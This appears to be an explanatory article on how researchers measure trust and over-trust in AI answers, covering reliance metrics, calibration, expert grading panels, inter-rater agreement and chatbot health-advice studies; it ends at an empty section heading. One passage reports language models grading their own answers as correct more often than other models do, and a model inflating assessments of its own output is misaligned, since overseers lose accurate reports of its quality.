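# How people judge the trustworthiness of AI answers: expert ratings, user satisfaction and over-trust in confidence labels and citations

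## What trust in an AI answer means and how it is measured

Large language models are computer programs that developers train on enormous amounts of writing to predict which words come next, and then train further to respond to questions in ways that people rate highly. The resulting systems, such as ChatGPT, answer fluently on almost any subject. Search engines now place similar answers above their lists of links. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 queries through Google in seven countries. Google returned an AI-written summary for 42% of the queries sent from the United States and for 51% of health queries across all seven countries.

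A false sentence can continue a text as naturally as a true one, so fluency does not guarantee accuracy. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) write in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that models answer confidently whether they are right or wrong, so a confident tone is little evidence of accuracy.

Designers have tried to give readers a better basis for judging AI answers by adding confidence indicators and source attribution. A confidence indicator is a label, percentage, colour or phrase that tells the user how sure the system is of an answer. One version colours passages green where the model's confidence is high and orange where it is low. Source attribution means citations, links or quoted passages shown as support. Either feature could help readers pick out the bad answers, or could just make all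 answers look more reliable, including the bad ones. Telling these outcomes apart requires careful terms and measures, because much of the research uses "trust" to mean several different things.

### A belief, a behaviour and a property of the system

Trust is a belief that an answer or system is correct and dependable. Most studies start from Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer or acting on it. Trustworthiness is how far an answer or system deserves trust, which for factual questions depends mainly on how often it is right.

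Confusing the first two makes compatible results look contradictory. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments on explainable AI (XAI), the study of how to make AI decisions understandable. Lai and Tan found that explanations raised trust in a program that spotted fake hotel reviews, while Cheng and colleagues found that explaining a university admissions algorithm left trust unchanged. Both results can be true, because Lai and Tan counted how often people went along with the program and Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire.

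Trust and reliance are not reliable measures of each other. The interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) included students who thought little of AI's competence but relied on it heavily. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one explained. In an older experiment that Scharowski and colleagues cite, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others, yet were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the lack of an alternative all affect how people act, regardless of how much they trust a system.

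More trust is therefore not always better. If users believe a system is right 70% of the time, a label that raises their trust helps them when the system is actually right 95% of the time but harms them when it is right only 60% of the time. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, call trust "warranted" when it matches trustworthiness. They add that distrust of a bad system is also warranted, which designers tend to neglect. Over-trust is trust higher than the accuracy of the answer or system warrants. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013), in *What we don't understand about trust*, similarly criticized the common call to rebuild trust in public life as misdirected.

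### Asking people

Scharowski and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. The simplest questionnaire is a single item, such as "How much do you trust this answer?", rated from 1 to 7. It takes seconds to complete, so researchers can repeat it after every AI answer. But one question captures only one aspect of trust, and scores are seldom comparable across studies because research teams tend to write their own questions.

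With a multi-item scale, people rate several statements and researchers average the ratings. The most widely used scale dates from 2000 and has 12 items. Seven are positive ("I am confident in the system", "The system is reliable") and five are negative ("The system is deceptive"). Researchers usually reverse the negative ones before averaging, so a 2 out of 7 on "deceptive" counts as a 6. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested this scale on short written scenarios. People who read that an AI assistant had found them a good phone plan gave the assistant an average of 5.03 out of 7. Those who read that it had found them a plan with poor reception and too little data gave it 3.38. McGrath and colleagues also cut the scale to three items, on confidence, reliability and trust, and found that the short version worked about as well.

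These trust scores, together with background variables, accounted for at least 70% of the variation in people's stated intentions to use the system. But nobody in the study actually used one, and McGrath and colleagues note that people don't always act on their intentions. The differences between the systems being compared were also very large. In the 2024 experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, with 1,485 participants, the untrustworthy chatbot claimed that the sky is brown. A scale that can tell that chatbot from a reliable one may still miss the difference between a system that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time.

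Other scales measure different things. Li and Aral focused on the answer itself, asking people to rate whether a search answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. De Duro (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, built a six-item scale that separates reasoned from emotional trust in language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses ten items, some on the AI system's competence, some on its developers' good intentions and some on the user's readiness to act on its output. If the ten items are averaged, a user who thinks the developers mean well but the system's facts are unreliable can score the same as one who thinks the reverse. The questionnaire also appears under the heading "Subjective reliance", a typical example of how loosely "trust" and "reliance" are used.

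Papers usually vouch for such scales with Cronbach's alpha, a number that normally lies between 0 and 1. It measures internal consistency, the degree to which people's answers to the different items rise and fall together. In its standardised form, which *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* sets out, it depends on just the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

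α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.75, and twelve items with the same average correlation give 0.92, so alpha can rise just because a scale has more items, not better ones. Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, report that recommended values range from 0.70 to 0.95, and warn that a value above 0.90 may mean that some items are the same question in different words. The three-item trust scale reached 0.97. By the formula above, that requires an average correlation of about 0.92, so its three items are close to being the same question.

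A high alpha does not show that the items measure a single thing, although *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* found researchers drawing that conclusion. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* repeats a calculation for a questionnaire that covers three unrelated traits, with only weak correlations among the items for each. Its alpha rises from 0.28 with six items to 0.64 with eighteen. McGrath and colleagues found an alpha of 0.94 for the 12-item trust scale, but their analysis still split the items into two clusters, roughly trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues found the same split in 2024. Their two-part model fitted the data better than a single dimension did, though one of the usual measures of fit remained poor. McGrath and colleagues allow that the split may come from wording some items negatively.

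Alpha also does not show whether the scale measures trust rather than, say, liking, or whether the trust is deserved. People could agree strongly and consistently with all 12 statements about a system that is wrong half the time. A score of 5.2 out of 7 does not correspond to any level of accuracy, so a scale can show that trust went up but not, on its own, that it went too high. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), which reviews these instruments, also concludes that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgment.

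A single item avoids this problem if it asks people for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that an answer is correct. Their belief is then on the same scale as accuracy, so a researcher can subtract one from the other.

### Watching what people do

The plainest behavioural measure is acceptance, the share of answers that people take as correct or adopt as their own. Where people can answer for themselves, researchers often collect a first answer, then show the AI's answer and allow a revision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this two-step design in 20 of them. It lets a researcher count switches, the cases in which someone changes their answer after seeing the AI's. For numerical estimates the equivalent is the weight of advice:

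weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 200, sees an AI estimate of 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

Recording a person's answer before they see the AI's helps show whether the AI influenced them. If both independently make the same mistake, a simple count records that the person accepted a wrong answer, though the AI changed nothing. Some studies therefore look only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. They count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI's is wrong. This method works less well for the questions people typically bring to a chatbot, because they have no first answer to defend. Palod and colleagues deliberately studied that situation. They gave high-school graduates problems from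 an Indian engineering entrance exam that most could follow but not solve, and had them judge whether the AI's answer was right.

Researchers also log clicks on sources, time spent reading, scrolling and, as in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), copying and pasting. These behaviors are easier to record than to interpret. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI search clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results, so a click on a citation may reflect interest as easily as doubt. A click counts as checking only if the reader then compares the source with the answer and rejects the answer if the two don't match.

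### The error rates and the confidence measures

Once a researcher knows which answers are right, acceptance yields two error rates:

overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

underreliance rate = right answers rejected / all right answers

Studies need to report both overreliance and underreliance. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 of the 22 studies reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. If a study reports only overreliance, anything that makes people more suspicious of all AI answers, including correct ones, will look like a success.

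Measures of over-trust can also move in opposite directions because their denominators differ. Palod and colleagues report "false trust", the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. In their experiment, half the AI's answers were wrong. False trust was 47.3% among people who saw only the answer and 43.9% among those who also saw an argument for it, so the argument helped on that measure. But the overreliance rate, the share of *wrong* answers that people accepted, was higher with the argument, at 58.0% compared with 54.2%. People who saw the argument accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and the increase was larger for right answers. Palod and colleagues write that such explanations raised false trust, but their own figures show that it fell. Overreliance did rise, though with 25 people in each group, a difference of four points is weak evidence of an effect.

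Stated probabilities allow finer measures. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct: of the answers rated at 80%, about 80% should be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use the standard summary, expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average over the bins according to their size:

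calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% confident in each of another 50, of which 30 are right. Confidence is 20 points too high in the first group and exact in the second, so the calibration error is 0.10. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A study of over-trust therefore also needs the signed difference, average confidence minus accuracy.

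Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one right and one wrong answer at random. AUC is the probability that the right one got the higher confidence rating, with ties counting as half:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer is rated higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all right–wrong pairs

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone who rates every answer from an 80%-accurate system at 80% has a calibration error of zero but an AUC of 0.5, because their ratings match the system's overall accuracy without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

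Confidence has two owners here, the reader and the model. A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might produce, and researchers can read off the probability it gave to its chosen answer. Users ordinarily never see that number. Steyvers and colleagues call the distance between people's confidence in an answer and the model's own the calibration gap. They illustrate it with an invented question on which the model's confidence is 0.46 and the reader's is 0.95. In the analysis itself they compare calibration errors:

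calibration gap = reader's calibration error − model's calibration error

The two versions can give different results. If the model is underconfident by 10 points and the reader is overconfident by 10, their confidence differs by 20 points, but the formula gives zero. The discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus the reader's. Steyvers and colleagues found both gaps when readers saw the models' ordinary explanations.

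### A label that helps and harms at once

An invented example shows how these measures can differ. A system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Users judge them once without a label and once with a "high confidence" label on every answer.

| | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Underreliance rate | 15% | 5% |
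| Overreliance rate | 50% | 75% |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 78 | 81 |

A judgment is correct when the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so the totals are 68 + 10 = 78 without the label and 76 + 5 = 81 with it. The label made overreliance much worse, since users caught only five errors instead of ten. Overall accuracy still rose because right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, and users accepted eight more of them.

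Whether the label is worth having depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. With the label, people accept five more wrong answers and reject eight fewer right ones. That is an improvement if the two mistakes are equally bad, but not if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The label is probably fine for a pub quiz, but it is not fine for drug doses.

Total acceptance can also mislead, in a different way. Without the label, users accept half of the system's wrong answers, even though the total they accept (78) is close to the number it gets right (80). With the label, AUC falls from 0.675 to 0.60 when accept and reject are treated as two levels of confidence. This doesn't establish that the label made users worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a two-level AUC can fall when people become readier to accept everything, even if their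 underlying ability is almost unchanged. Graded confidence ratings would be needed to settle the question.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual error rates on related grounds. Someone who cannot spot any of the 20 errors does best by accepting all 100 answers. They would make 80 correct judgments, two more than the users without labels, but their overreliance rate would be 100%. It seems odd to call that overreliance. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own, and compare it with the rate an ideally rational person would choose given the same information. They then split the shortfall in performance into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

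Their scheme better shows what a user should have done, but it requires a record of each person's own answer, which many chatbot studies lack. The simpler rates still show how often users accepted wrong answers, which is the harm people worry about.

### What it takes to show over-trust

To show that an indicator causes over-trust, researchers must first know which answers are correct. This is easy with multiple-choice and trivia questions. Longer answers need expert graders, who may disagree, so researchers measure their agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa. Some questions have no agreed answer. Li and Aral's topics, for example, included whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. An experiment on such a question can show that links raise trust, but not that the resulting level of trust is too high.

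A study of over-trust in an indicator, such as a confidence label or citation, also needs a comparison group that sees the same answers without it. People may over-trust an answer because it is fluent or long, and if everyone sees the indicator, researchers cannot separate its effect from these other causes. Random assignment accounts for most other differences between the groups.

The most easily missed requirement is to include cases in which the indicator itself is wrong, such as a "high confidence" label on a false answer or a link to a page that does not support the claim. If every label in an experiment is accurate, following the labels is sensible and is not evidence of over-trust. Steyvers and colleagues included wrong labels by rotating the wording, so that the same answer appeared about equally often with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure", whether or not it was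 correct. Li and Aral mixed broken and invented links with valid ones.

A study also needs enough cases where the AI is wrong. In the invented example, the rise in overreliance comes from just five answers out of 20, a difference that chance could easily produce if those were all the data. This is one reason experimenters often make the AI wrong far more frequently than a real product would be, as Palod and colleagues did with half their items. Doing so makes the experiment less realistic, since people who notice that a system keeps failing may grow more careful than they would be at home.

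## Expert panels that grade answers, and how far the experts agree

A three-paragraph answer about whether to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets can't be marked against an answer key. To decide whether such an answer is right, researchers assemble an expert panel, a group of people qualified in the subject who grade answers using a rubric, or written list of criteria. Medicine has many studies of this kind. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) counted at least 137 evaluations of chatbot health advice published within a year of ChatGPT's release.

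The panel's mistakes carry over into every measure built on its grades. In the previous section's invented example, users without a label accepted 68 of 80 right answers and 10 of 20 wrong ones. If the panel mistakenly marked four of the right answers wrong, and users accepted those four as readily as the other right answers, the measured overreliance rate would be about 56% instead of 50%.

### How researchers build a panel

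Researchers who write their own questions can unintentionally choose ones that a chatbot handles unusually well or badly. Drawing at random from questions that people really asked guards against this selection bias. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL* (earlier called LongQAEval), sampled 100 patient questions from the health platform K Health. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, deliberately selected their 3,800 exam-style questions differently. For four-fifths of them, none of five language models had reproduced the reference answer word for word. Many answers in such a set are debatable, so it tests graders well, but it is a poor guide to how often the models are right in general.

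A chatbot can answer the same question differently from one session to the next, so a researcher who asks several times could keep whichever answer suits their argument. Researchers can guard against this by deciding beforehand which answer counts and by recording the model version, the date and the number of sessions. Fewer than 40% of the early studies that the CHART Collaborative reviewed reported key details such as the date or the number of sessions.

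Recruiting several graders from different specialties keeps the habits of any one person or profession from deciding the result. Bologna and colleagues hired six physicians through a freelance site and put them through two pilot rounds, in which they had to justify any large disagreement with the others. The ten physicians who graded for Philipp and colleagues were all co-authors of the study, which secures their commitment but means they may hope for a particular result.

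Blinding, or hiding who wrote each answer, stops graders from judging an answer by the reputation of its source. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), two senior clinicians graded 40 attempts by four AI models at clinical tasks without seeing the names of the models or their makers, or the models' overall scores. However, an answer's style can still reveal who wrote it. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, the physicians' answers averaged 106 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-4's 124 and Llama's 170, so an attentive grader could probably guess who wrote some of them from length alone.

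A rubric keeps graders from each applying their own standard. Researchers should write it before they see any results, or they may adjust it to fit them. It works best with worked examples for borderline cases. For example, Philipp and colleagues gave their physicians the question of which vitamin matters for blood clotting. "Vitamin K" and its chemical name are both right, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is wrong because it is too general. The physicians could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer.

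Graders then work alone, because someone who has seen a senior colleague's mark may adjust their own to match it more closely. For studies in which an AI system also grades, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends hiding the AI's score and confidence, and the other clinicians' ratings, from each clinician on the first pass. Agreement between graders is also weak evidence if they confer before marking, because they will then agree very often.

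Finally, someone has to settle the disagreements, usually an extra expert or the original graders through discussion. Researchers should fix the method in advance so that they can't settle each dispute the way they prefer. In the German study, two physicians graded each answer in the main part of the set, and 2,770 of 18,000 answers were left without a majority. A tenth physician's vote resolved 92% of those. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered 500 questions about cancer patients' records. They agreed directly on 326, an adjudicator settled another 143, and the researchers excluded the last 31 because the experts or the adjudicator had abstained. Such exclusions are hard to avoid, but they remove the questions experts find hardest, so the accuracy figure describes a somewhat easier set than the original.

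Settling disputes also makes the final grades look more certain than they were, because readers see one verdict per answer and can't tell a unanimous verdict from a two-to-one split. Agreement statistics should therefore be calculated from the original, independent grades, as they were in *Seeing Is Not Acting*.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest statistic is the percentage of answers on which two graders gave the same mark. It flatters panels that grade mostly good answers. Suppose two physicians each approve 90 of 100 answers:

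| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| A rejects | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 83 + 3 = 86 answers, which sounds impressive. But two people who each approved 90% of the answers at random, without reading them, would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved:

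kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, agreement is "substantial" from about 0.61.

The low value reflects real disagreement. Of the 17 answers that at least one of the two physicians rejected, both rejected only three. This is a problem for studies of overreliance, which depend on identifying exactly which answers are wrong.

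A well-known drawback of kappa is that it depends on the mix of answers as well as on the graders. If the same physicians had each approved 50 of the 100 answers and still agreed on 86, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72. In a real example from Philipp and colleagues, pairs of physicians agreed on 82.9% of the answers by the model Gemma 3 27B, with a kappa of 0.66. For the smaller Gemma 3 4B, they agreed on 89.1% of the answers, but kappa was slightly lower, at 0.62. The smaller model was right only 13.6% of the time, so graders who mostly answered "incorrect" would often have agreed by chance. Across all five models, raw agreement averaged 84.1% and kappa averaged 0.61.

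The effect can be much larger. On one set of 40 questions in the myeloma study, the experts agreed 75% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.34 because nearly three-quarters of the answers were "False". On another set from the same hospital database, agreement was 81% and kappa was 0.74.

Some researchers avoid the problem by using a different formula. Randolph's kappa, which Bologna and colleagues use, sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible grades, regardless of the grades given. With two grades, chance agreement is always 50%, and the two physicians in the table score 0.72 instead of 0.22 on the same 100 answers. If a paper reports "kappa" without naming the version or without providing the underlying table, readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects careful grading or the choice of formula.

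On a rating scale, agreement also depends on whether close marks count as a match. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians graded the output of AI emergency-triage tools on a six-point scale. Before settling their differences, they gave identical marks for medical jargon 90% of the time, but for the accuracy of the diagnosis only 25% of the time. Counting marks one point apart as agreement raises the figure for diagnosis to 77.5%. The clinicians also rated "user trust", which meant guessing what a user would feel rather than measuring trust, and their marks matched exactly in 47.5% of cases.

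For ratings on a scale, a weighted kappa penalises large gaps between ratings more than small ones. In the common quadratic version, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The two clinicians in *Seeing Is Not Acting* rated overall quality on a seven-point scale and reached a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.82, which is very high for this kind of work.

### Where the disagreement comes from

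HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests AI replies in health conversations and includes physicians' judgments of whether replies met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one reply, and most cases had two graders. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all judgments were "met", chance alone would give about 65% agreement, so the disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

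Borgohain and Mariathas then asked why the grades varied. The criterion explains 15.8% of the variation, since replies meet some criteria more easily than others. The physician explains only 2.4%, which means that few graders were consistently harsh or lenient. Neither factor explains the remaining 81.8%, which they attribute to individual cases.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between good and bad replies on which both physicians agreed, because the statistical model had no separate term for the case. The disagreement rate can be used to separate the two roughly. With two yes-or-no grades per case, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Physicians differing over the same reply therefore account for about 60% of the variation. Hardly any of the total variation comes from some physicians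 being stricter graders than others.

Very little predicts which cases two physicians will disagree on. The criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the measure. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and a model using features such as reply length and criterion wording reached an AUC of only 0.58. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good or bad replies and disagree on middling ones, but part of that pattern is automatic because the quality measure came from the same grades.

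Missing information is the most useful clue to why graders disagree. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was unsettled and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. When the medicine is unsettled, physicians may find it easy to agree that an honest reply should admit the doubt. Clearer questions with more context should reduce disagreement, though the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of it.

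No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read borderline breast biopsies and gave the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time. If people who grade chatbot replies are similarly inconsistent, no rubric will bring two of them into close agreement.

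Removing outlying graders from a panel is not worth much effort. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 percentage points. More graders per answer would help more. Even a panel with few graders per answer can estimate a system's overall accuracy fairly well, because case-by-case differences largely cancel out in an average over thousands of answers. But they don't cancel out for any single answer, which is a problem for experiments that show users a few dozen answers and need each one labelled correctly.

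### Grading whole answers or single sentences

A long answer can contain nine true sentences and one dangerous one, and a grader who gives the whole answer a single grade must weigh them together. Bologna and colleagues tested whether grading sentence by sentence works better. They used 100 patient questions, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and three physicians graded each answer. Every grader alternated between grading whole answers and grading individual sentences, so that practice and fatigue would not favour one method.

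Grading individual sentences instead of whole answers raised agreement on correctness from a Randolph's kappa of 0.74 to about 0.9, but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. The drop was probably because a sentence that seems irrelevant alone can make sense in context. Agreement on whether an answer conveyed the risks of a treatment, which requires graders to notice what is missing, was poor with both methods, between 0.24 and 0.43.

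The agreement scores for correctness deserve some caution because nearly all the sentences were correct, and in that situation Randolph's kappa gives much higher values than Cohen's. The improvement from 0.74 to 0.90 means raw agreement rose from about 83% to 93% on a three-point scale. That is a real gain, but it does not show that the physicians agreed on which few sentences were wrong.

The grading method also changed the ranking. When graded whole, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness, behind GPT-4's at 0.92 and Llama's at 0.93. When graded sentence by sentence, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders of whole answers gave the longer AI answers credit for their length and style. If so, many panels that rank chatbots above doctors may do so partly because the chatbots' answers are longer.

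Another possible explanation is that the short answers left out something important. A physician who grades the whole answer can mark it down for an omission even if every sentence in it is true. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could test them by having physicians grade long and short versions of the same answer with identical medical content.

Sentence grading took almost twice as long as whole-answer grading, averaging 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Grading three randomly chosen sentences instead of six took about as long as whole-answer grading and gave very similar scores. This works well for estimating a system's average accuracy but poorly for certifying that a particular answer is safe, since a dangerous sentence may go ungraded.

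Readers can rarely check how far expert graders agreed. Bologna and colleagues examined 14 earlier studies that used expert graders and found that only four reported the level of agreement and just one released the individual ratings.

### What health panels measure

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people graded AI answers on health. They use "reliability" for roughly what is called trustworthiness here, and sorted the studies' many criteria into six groups:

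| Criterion | Studies using it (of 71) | What graders typically judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56 | Whether the answer is factually correct and follows guidelines |
| Relevance | 38 | Whether it addresses the question and gives usable advice |
| Completeness | 37 | Whether it covers the essential points |
| Clarity | 27 | Whether the intended reader can understand it |
| Safety | 18 | Whether it could cause harm or confusion |
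| Consistency | 13 | Whether it contradicts itself or changes when someone asks again |

Only a quarter of the studies graded safety. Just one checked whether answers included suitable warnings, and only ten checked whether credible evidence or sources supported the answer, although readers need these to verify a claim.

Studies often use the same word for different criteria. Yang and colleagues found that "usefulness" meant relevance in one study, completeness in another and clarity in a third, and that five studies did not define their criteria. Readers therefore can't compare an average usefulness score of 4.2 out of 5 in one paper with a 3.8 in another. Twenty-three studies used rubrics devised by their own researchers, and only two used a validated instrument on its own.

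Panels were also small. Twenty-two of the 71 studies had only one or two graders, and most drew their clinicians from a single specialty. Agreement can't be calculated with only one grader. Some studies asked clinicians to judge how understandable or empathetic an answer would be to a patient, though patients are better placed to judge this. Lay readers can rate the same answers differently from experts.

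Reviews of study quality are equally critical. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist for bias in this research, covering the questions, reference answers, AI answers, graders and outcomes. It cites one review that rated only 40 of 168 studies at low risk of bias, though that review used a general-purpose tool poorly suited to chatbot studies. Another review, covering the 137 early studies, found that many either did not use blinding or did not describe it.

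### Recent verdicts on chatbots

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues (*BMJ Open*, 2026) put questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok, and collected 250 answers. Two experts per subject graded the answers and found 49.6% problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional advice. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, and that most of the highly problematic answers came from open-ended questions.

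That figure comes from questions that Tiller and colleagues wrote to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so it isn't the error rate an ordinary user should expect. They acknowledge that this approach may have overstated the problem. The result is fairly alarming, though the systems tested are now almost two years old.

Studies of newer systems are smaller. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested ChatGPT 5.5, Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity with 11 questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers (18%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini, and none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. With so few answers, the true error rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 32%, and the true harm rate could be as high as about 7%.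 *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* examined 290 answers on vegetarian and vegan diets and found potentially harmful content from all five chatbots tested.

Chatbots have improved since early 2025, but the fall from 50% to 18% doesn't measure how much, because the questions, the graders and the definition of a bad answer all changed between the studies.

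### Agreement, truth and caution

Experts can agree and still be wrong. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) illustrates this with 5,105 HealthBench judgments that GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each made. If the clinicians were right whenever they agreed with each other, and GPT-4.1 was wrong whenever they split, GPT-4.1 would be 66% accurate and the clinicians 88%. But the same counts are also consistent with GPT-4.1 being right every time and the clinicians only 79% of the time. The agreement figures don't favour either case, so researchers would need evidence from outside the panel to decide, such as what happened to patients who received the treatment.

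The second scenario is far-fetched in practice, and clinicians' shared judgment is usually the best standard available. The argument is stronger where clinicians disagree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged whether an AI system's warnings were meaningful. They used the same guidelines and transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement, so the system's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments the researchers treated as correct.

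High agreement can also hide the most serious failures. The same paper gives a hypothetical example in which an AI grader agrees with clinicians on 90% of medical notes but misses all five unsafe ones. Because most of the notes are safe, these misses barely lower the overall agreement. Studies should therefore also report how many of the bad answers a grader caught.

Researchers increasingly use language models as graders because physicians are expensive. Philipp and colleagues compared nine models with their ten physicians. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.69 against the physicians' majority verdict. Individual physicians averaged 0.71 against the majority of their colleagues, so by this measure the model agreed with the majority about as well as a physician did.

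The physicians abstained when a question was beyond them. The typical physician declined to grade 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, and seven of the nine models abstained in about 0.5% of cases or fewer. Kappa doesn't reflect this difference because it leaves out every answer on which a grader abstained, so a physician who passes hard questions to a specialist can get the same score as a model that always gives a verdict. Philipp and colleagues note that rare abstention doesn't prove the models were overconfident, since nobody tested whether their abstentions would have fallen on the answers they graded wrongly.

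Four of the five models that graded their own answers were also biased towards them, marking them correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did. A company that uses its own model to grade its chatbot is therefore likely to get inflated scores.

### From a grade to a reader's decision

A well-run panel assesses the quality of particular answers to particular questions against stated criteria. Experimenters can use its ratings to label answers as right or wrong, or to show that one system makes more errors than another on the same questions. The ratings don't measure what happens when people use the system themselves. Patients may describe their symptoms badly and get an answer to the wrong question, or stop reading before the warning in the last paragraph. Experts also learn different things about a tool from using it in their own work than from grading its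 answers.

The panel's grades don't measure how users act on the answers either. The panel in the *BMJ Open* study would have rated 49.6% of the answers problematic whether readers believed all of the problematic answers (an overreliance rate of 100%) or none of them (a rate of zero).

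## Small user studies in which experts try an AI tool

Developers of AI tools for professionals often test a prototype by having a few experts try it. Typically, ten to thirty people take a short tutorial, work on a few realistic cases for about an hour, and then rate the tool's accuracy, helpfulness and trustworthiness. Many prototypes display confidence indicators or sources. These studies are cheap and good at revealing what bothers users, but their trust scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

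### Three recent studies

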